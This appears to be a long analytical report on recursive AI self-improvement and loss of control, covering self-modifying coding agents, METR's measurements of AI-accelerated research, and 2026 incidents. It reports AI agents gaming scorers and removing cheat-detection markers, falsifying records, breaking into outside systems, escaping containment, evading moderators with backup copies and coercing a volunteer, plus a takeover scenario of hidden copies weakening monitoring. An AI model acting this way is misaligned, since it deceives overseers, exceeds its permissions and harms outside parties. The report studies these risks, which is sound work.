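The Darwin Gödel Machine appeared in 2025, built by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with software that lets it carry out a programming task on its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the details. The first agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then went through 80 rounds:

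1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and those with few offspring so far.
2. The agent reads records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 and finally on 200 if it does well enough.

Agents are tested in stages because they can do well on a small test by luck, and running the full test every time would cost too much. An agent that can solve 20% of tasks has about a 12% chance of solving at least four out of ten. Over 80 rounds, nine or ten agents that were no better than the original would appear to have doubled its ability. With 200 tasks, that mistake is practically impossible.

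On SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in published software, the share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to produce several solutions and choose between them. These changes also helped when the researchers substituted other language models.

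Two comparisons show where the 30-point gain came from. When the original agent designed all the changes, so that later agents could not use their own improvements to make the next one, the best score was about 39%. About 11 points of the gain therefore depended on agents becoming better at modifying agents, which is evidence of recursion. The archive mattered even more. Without it, when the system always built on the latest version, the best score was about 23%. Improvements often came from going back to an agent that had looked unpromising, which would be unnecessary if each machine were better than the last.

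*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the language model was frozen throughout. People also chose the goal, the test and the rule for picking parent agents. Agents did build better agents, so the system met the threshold assumption for the software around the model, but it did not test closure.

EURISKO's problem also came back. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. The Self-Taught Optimizer had earlier produced a program that exploited a scoring error to get an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%.

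### AlphaEvolve and its own underlying model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, came closer to changing the model itself. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best versions. Among other things, DeepMind applied it to code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made that code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

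This completes a loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But cutting training time by 1% lets the same computers do only about 1% more training, and at that rate it would take about 69 rounds to double the amount. DeepMind said that each round takes months, so at two rounds a year the doubling would take about 34 years. AlphaEvolve also sped up other parts of Google's computing, and a system that improved many parts of the training would reach that doubling much sooner. Engineers still had to choose the problem, write the tests, and decide whether to use the result.

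### Later systems

Several groups have since tried to remove one fixed part or another. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, built at the University of Bristol in 2025, does tasks and also edits all of its own code, so it has no separate program for making changes. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a task.

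When the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents, it favours agents that are good at fixing software, on the assumption that they will also be good at improving themselves. Researchers at KAUST found that agents good at one are often not good at the other. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. When given a stronger model, the resulting agent matched the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of tasks.

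This finding weakens Good's inference from general ability to skill at design. An ultraintelligent machine is good at design by his definition, but a machine that is better only at most tasks may not be. At least in these experiments, ability at the task was a poor guide to ability at self-improvement.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses broader evidence to revise agents. Earlier systems usually revised an agent in response to one failure on one task, so a change might fix that task without helping on others. The new system compares results across many tasks and several lines of descent before changing an agent, much as Gregor Mendel compared generations of peas. It found general improvements in how agents organise their work, which improved their coding performance.

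Other systems from 2026 change the improvement process. Hyperagents can edit how they modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains in more than one field. Dream-RSI replays records of earlier searches to learn where to search next, but leaves its coding agent unchanged. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its judges along with its agents, but keeps the judges fixed for a period at a time. If this works over long periods, it would remove the fixed test, which has been the hardest part to give up.

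Without a reliable test, the loops soon stop producing improvements. Zhang and colleagues report that a language model that criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds. If nothing outside the model shows which answers are right, its revisions often make them worse. Models trained repeatedly on text written by other models can also lose rare kinds of content and produce less varied text with each generation. People avoid much of this trouble by checking their ideas against the world, and a program that can run experiments can do the same. Self-improvement will therefore probably go furthest in fields where results are easy to check, such as programming.

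No system so far has shown gains that clearly grew from round to round. Their scores are on different scales and cannot be compared with each other, but the course of each one still bears on the compounding assumption:

| System | What it changed | Size of gain | Rounds | Later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Its concepts | About 200 discoveries before it faltered | One continuous run | Shrank, as the hit rate fell from 62.5% to under 10% |
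| EURISKO, on fleets | Its concepts, designs and heuristics | Two tournament wins | About 10,000 battles before the first win | Came faster in the second year, with Lenat's help |
| Self-modifying policies | Their own way of learning | No common measure | Continuous | Had to keep the reward rate rising, but not accelerating |
| Gödel machine | Any part of its software, after a proof | None in practice | None | Not tested |
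| Self-Taught Optimizer, with GPT-4 | The improver program | A higher score on test problems | A few | Too few rounds to tell |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around the model | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | 80 | Uneven, with no clear acceleration |
| AlphaEvolve, on Gemini | Code used in training | 1% less training time | One | Not tested |

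## Can AI systems do AI research, and has that sped up progress?

The self-improving programs of 2025 worked on problems that people had chosen and could score. The leading AI companies now use AI throughout their own research, which tests the same idea on a much larger scale. AI could do most of this research without speeding it up if the slowest steps still depend on people or scarce computing power, so whether AI can do research and whether it has sped up progress need separate evidence.

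### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them about ten times as long after a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

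Most of these tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. It does not mean that a model could replace a researcher for 27 hours, because a researcher also has to decide what to work on and whether the result matters.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong contributor reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

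Even when the doubling time is steady, the difficulty that models overcome can also vary from one doubling to the next. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more regularly beyond half an hour, so this problem mostly affects the earlier part of the trend.

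### Tasks that require judgement

METR also gave models tasks that have no answer key, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI found a similar gap in its own work, where its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

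*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. The researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers were asked to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars to answer those questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

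Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course substantially after that. When an AI reviewer criticised their work, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The agents could do the engineering, but they chose poor research directions and did not recover from those choices.

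Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach after working on the question for months. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued publicly that AI would change the world slowly. They acknowledged that this could have influenced the research, and recruited colleagues who did not all share their views. The study tested the models together with the software that organised their work, and better software might have prevented some of the failures, such as the unspent budget.

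### Why checkable success may not carry over

Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can check the answer. A model might attempt a coding problem and receive a score a thousand times in a day. A researcher who spends three months on each direction gets only four results a year, and never learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

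Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools and which had not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. But that test had only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

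This would matter less if companies could improve AI mainly through work whose results can be checked. Some of their goals allow this, such as making a model cheaper to run or better at predicting text. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid progress on such goals but doubt that it would lead to recursive self-improvement across AI research as a whole. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether recursive self-improvement requires the kind of open-ended research that their agents failed at.

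The rejected papers and METR's judgement tasks count against the closure assumption for the models tested, because people would still have had to choose the research direction or design the tests. Later models may not need this help, and METR's ratings suggest that models' judgement is improving. Epoch AI has proposed tracking such changes with a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. If nearly all the tasks reached 5 but a few stayed near 0, those few would show where the loop still depends on people.

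### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Companies often describe AI's effect on their research as a "speed-up", but the word can refer to four different findings:

| Finding | How to measure it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more of the code | Count the code | Longer or less useful code |
| Individual tasks go faster | Time people on the same task with different tools | Easy or unusual tasks |
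| Overall progress goes faster | Compare yearly gains in ability | More staff, more computing power or a new method |
| AI makes progress go faster | Estimate what the same staff and computers would achieve without it | Mistakes in that estimate |

Only the last finding shows that AI is contributing to faster progress, and even that is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because AI might double the pace once without the gains compounding.

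### Code and individual tasks

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in May that most people he met at the leading companies used AI to write all their code.

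Producing more code doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect more directly, in a pilot experiment on a single task. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

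Random assignment is a major strength because it makes it unlikely that better researchers chose the better model. But the experiment covered one task with a measurable result and compared two AI models. It does not show how much faster people were than they would be without AI, or whether the company's research as a whole went faster.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the survey was little evidence of this.

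### What Google and OpenAI report

In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to increases in its computing power and investment.

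About six weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

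The two accounts can both be true. Developers can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be doing a large share of the work without speeding up progress, if improvements have become harder to find and AI is making up the difference. Where the accounts conflict, the October report is better evidence of the pace of progress because it relies on measurements and the interview includes none.

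OpenAI has published a measurement that seems to show a dramatic acceleration of progress in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought AI might bring a flood of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

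Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

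The usual relationship between loss and computing power predicts a slowdown, so the break needs an explanation, though AI is not the only possible one. A LessWrong post by gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

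The timing fits gw's account well, since the improvement began at about the time of that model. A catch-up would be temporary, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate over OpenAI's next few models, after the company has used up the delayed improvements, gw's explanation will become much less plausible.

The break also does not appear in two broader measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers offered in December to explain this. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model can become much better at predicting text without improving equally at tasks. If they are right, the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much faster OpenAI's models are becoming useful, including for research.

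### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

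The published estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests with checkable answers. Most of the figures below come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The figure that includes other companies comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

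| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-defined tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would make nearly two years of progress in one. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change.

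METR acknowledged that it had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Some staff estimated speed-ups as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic may have trained its models too narrowly for the tests, which would exaggerate their progress, and that Anthropic's progress had been comparatively slow before the break, which makes the later pace look faster. This slow start helps to explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies.

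Anthropic's redactions also mean readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help its competitors. This makes the conclusion harder to check, but METR saw the material and published its own judgement.

Some of the subject's closest observers did not expect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration.

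The estimate also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the July 2026 version of the policy, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

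Besides providing evidence about speed, the assessment found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently, which is evidence that the loop of self-improvement had not closed. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast while people still did some of the most important work.

### Separating AI from computing power and staff

A company's progress depends on the computing power it uses for training and on better methods, which let it get more out of the same computers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better methods have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training computation have usually been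 too high. If those estimates have become more exaggerated over time, outside researchers have credited computing power with too much of the progress.

Kaplan's statement supports METR's view that more training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It does not show whether people or AI systems found the better methods. Until recently, people found most of them. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

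Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose that growth in training compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to bring the total to four, so they must advance three times as fast. If better methods had contributed two-thirds of the progress from the start, they would need to advance 2.5 times as fast.

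Research on better methods itself needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that:

speed of finding better methods = (research labour)¹ᐟ² × (computing power for experiments)¹ᐟ²

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the speed of this research requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra puts the initial increase in labour at a factor of about four to nine. That factor would have to grow as the easier discoveries ran out, and might now be about ten. This is close to the highest guesses in Anthropic's polls, but those guesses are weak evidence for the reasons METR gave.

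In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli, who built the model that separates efficiency from capability, disputes the assumption about computing power. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is different from computing power for training, which METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research computing power an exponent of 0.45.

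For example, if both doubled, progress would be twice as fast. If only labour doubled, it would be 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46, times as fast, so labour alone would account for about 46% of the increase. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half.

Whether Tadepalli is right about Anthropic depends on how much research computing the company added, which he infers from its incentives. But his general point matters for the idea of an explosion, because if faster progress requires more and more chips for experiments, factories and money can limit the loop. Extra staff could affect the figures in a similar way, since a company that hires faster would also progress faster without help from AI.

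Another explanation does not involve help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same improvement from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later.

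This is a serious alternative, partly because it explains why Anthropic's estimate is lower when METR compares it with the whole industry. OpenAI's 2024 increase in pace also lasted without a loop, so a lasting increase does not by itself indicate one. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and had already allowed for other causes in late 2025. The public data cannot settle whether AI has kept the pace high since then.

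### Whether the acceleration compounds

Anthropic's published figures cover only one change of pace, so they fit either a single boost from AI or gains that compound. For example, a company's models might have gained 10 points a year on some index in the past and now gain 19. If AI has provided a single boost, they will gain about 19 points again next year. If the gains compound, the better models will speed up research further, and next year's gain will be greater than 19 even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

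Davidson separates these questions by following the loop one stage at a time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He asks what it implies about three links:

- More capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.
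- More labour produces more effective research. A doubling of speed counts against the view that computing power was already a severe bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later.
- More effective research produces more capable AI. Some recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected, such as those from reinforcement learning. This is slight evidence that the returns to research, r, are higher than Davidson had thought.

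The dispute over research computing affects how strong the evidence is for the second link. If Anthropic doubled its pace by adding labour alone, then labour can replace experiments to a useful extent. But if it also gave its researchers far more computing power, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what would happen on fixed hardware.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it would lead to superintelligence within a year. The calculation starts from a measured change of pace, but that measurement does not show that the acceleration compounds.

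## Does rapid improvement lead to loss of human control?

An intelligence explosion becomes a threat only if it also happens faster than people can respond, produces systems with unintended goals, and gives those systems enough power to overcome resistance. Growth in intelligence does not by itself imply any of these three conditions.

Rapid improvement need not lead to loss of human control, because a company could double its pace of research every year using models that stop when told to. A model with the wrong aim could also do serious damage even if it never improved again. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore not evidence about Claude's aims, nor does a model's bad behavior provide evidence that gains compound.

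Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in coding, but the same training can also teach a model to score well in ways its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Training with unintended results

Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour during training and hoping that the model generalises as they intended. The model may generalise differently, as in "emergent misalignment", where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it. The paper reproduced the effect in three families of models, including very small ones.

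The effect may be weaker than the best-known results suggest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that those results relied on hand-picked questions or on tests that resembled the training data. In cleaner tests, one open model gave misaligned answers only about 4% to 6% of the time. That rate is far below what a model with consistently bad aims would produce, but it would be high for a system working unsupervised.

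Developers can try to screen out harmful training data, but a screen catches only what it can recognise. Suppose a developer had one model write training data for another, with repeated attempts until the text passed an automated safety screen. Some of that text might still make the second model misaligned. This would show a weakness in the screen, but not that the first model had bad aims. Developers already train models partly on text written by other models, though, so a fault could in principle pass from one generation to the next in data that looks harmless.

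Publicly released models also show small biases that their makers probably did not intend. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans regards today's chatbots as a success for current methods, but thinks more capable systems will need to be far more reliable. He also suggests that good behaviour trained in one narrow area may spread to others, just as bad behaviour does.

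### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

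The agents were working on hacking exercises, an estimated 30% to 40% of which could not be solved in the permitted way. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the rules. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group.

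Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their methods could still have deceived people, since about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsified entries the investigators found, however, were small and obvious tests.

These findings about motive have two limits. The investigation's scope, agreed with OpenAI, did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

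Claude models also entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the cases mainly as operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated.

Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after finding a fourth case. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its actions reckless. In all four cases, Anthropic found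 no aims beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. In training, it had rewarded one version for giving up on tasks that had no legitimate solution, but it released the other because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. It is a small example of Vinge's worry that competition favours the less restricted machine.

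But developers can correct such faults. In simulated tasks that gave models an incentive to leave a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

Another experiment links the break-ins to reward hacking. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models in it. None carried out the attack, but a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit scoring flaws did in 38% of runs.

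The break-ins are strong evidence that capable systems can take serious actions nobody intended, for hours or days at a time. They resemble the danger Wiener warned about in 1960, of giving a machine the wrong purpose, because the agents were pursuing a test score. They also fit the instrumental convergence thesis, because the agents sought access to more computers to do well on an unrelated task. But they are not evidence that the agents had a stable aim of gaining power, because the investigators traced the agents' conduct to the exercises.

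None of these cases involved goals passed on through rounds of self-improvement either. The closest evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which AI models acting as researchers reduced the measured alignment failures of other models. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Small risks could add up over many generations. If each new generation had a 2% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault would reach about half after 34 generations. This assumes that the risk stays the same and nobody corrects old faults. If people find and fix faults between generations, as Anthropic has tried to do, the faults may not accumulate.

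### How quickly people respond

OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 followed an incident that shows how long it can take to stop a misbehaving model. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half hours passed before someone ended the run by hand.

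This was much slower than OpenAI had planned. Fortune had reported in August that new rules would give staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was a false alarm, or they would have to pause the run immediately. The September run continued for about five times as long.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

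The pause is good evidence that a company can stop its own work when it chooses to. However, the model did not resist being stopped, and the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem, which can be much longer. Nolan (2026) reported another case in Fortune, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the company did not disclose it until Reuters broke the story. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, the agents began posting there on 24 May and a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, creating backup copies when they detected that a moderator was deleting pages. The activity stopped on 22 June, about four weeks after it began, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

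Anthropic did not discover its fourth break-in, which took place in January 2026, until August. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete would nearly quadruple in seven months. Training a new model still takes weeks or months, so people who notice a problem within hours have time to act before the next round, but if they take seven months to notice it, they may be dealing with a much more capable system.

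Testing before release does not remove this delay, because it can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described pausing internal access to a long-running model after it showed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught.

### Why nobody can safely test power

Testing the power assumption directly would mean letting a system try to defeat people who were trying to stop it. If the assumption were true, the test could cause the disaster it was meant to investigate. If the system lost, the result would apply only to that system in those conditions. Fully testing the speed assumption has a similar problem, since it would require improvement too fast for people to interrupt.

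Simulations are safer but harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore does not reliably show how they would behave in a setting they believed to be real. Anthropic also expects that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically.

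Researchers can measure some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. METR's time horizons also show that models are quickly getting better at completing long software tasks. Neither measurement shows that a model could withstand a determined attempt to shut it down.

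The Hugging Face attack is partial evidence about such a contest. The agents got into the company's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining ones on 13 July. Most had stopped by then, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. The agents had not prepared to survive a shutdown, so the outcome is weak evidence about how agents that had prepared would fare.

A machine can also gain power by influencing people, as in Good's account of a machine that chose its own operators. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. This was a crude attempt at coercion and fell far short of controlling an institution.

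### Acting on a risk that cannot be fully tested

One view is that direct evidence will come too late. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company within another six months. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit more capable models as the company built them, and try to make the new models serve the group's interests. If governments and armed forces came to depend on those models, the group could eventually seize power. Cotra fears that later agents will hide their activity better, so there may never be another warning this clear.

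The 50% figure is an impression, and there is no scale for measuring it. Most of the later steps are also conjecture, including the one where agents pass their aims on to their successors. But her argument for acting early does not depend on the figure, because if people can observe the last step only when it is too late to reverse it, they have to judge the risk from the earlier steps.

The opposing view is that a step nobody can test deserves less weight. If every incident counts as a warning and every quiet month as a sign of concealment, no observation could count against the threat. Ordinary explanations may also be enough to account for the incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security specialist Ross McKerchar calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic agrees that its four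 incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions, so isolation is not the whole explanation. Good containment can stop harmful conduct, but it does not explain why the model attempted it.

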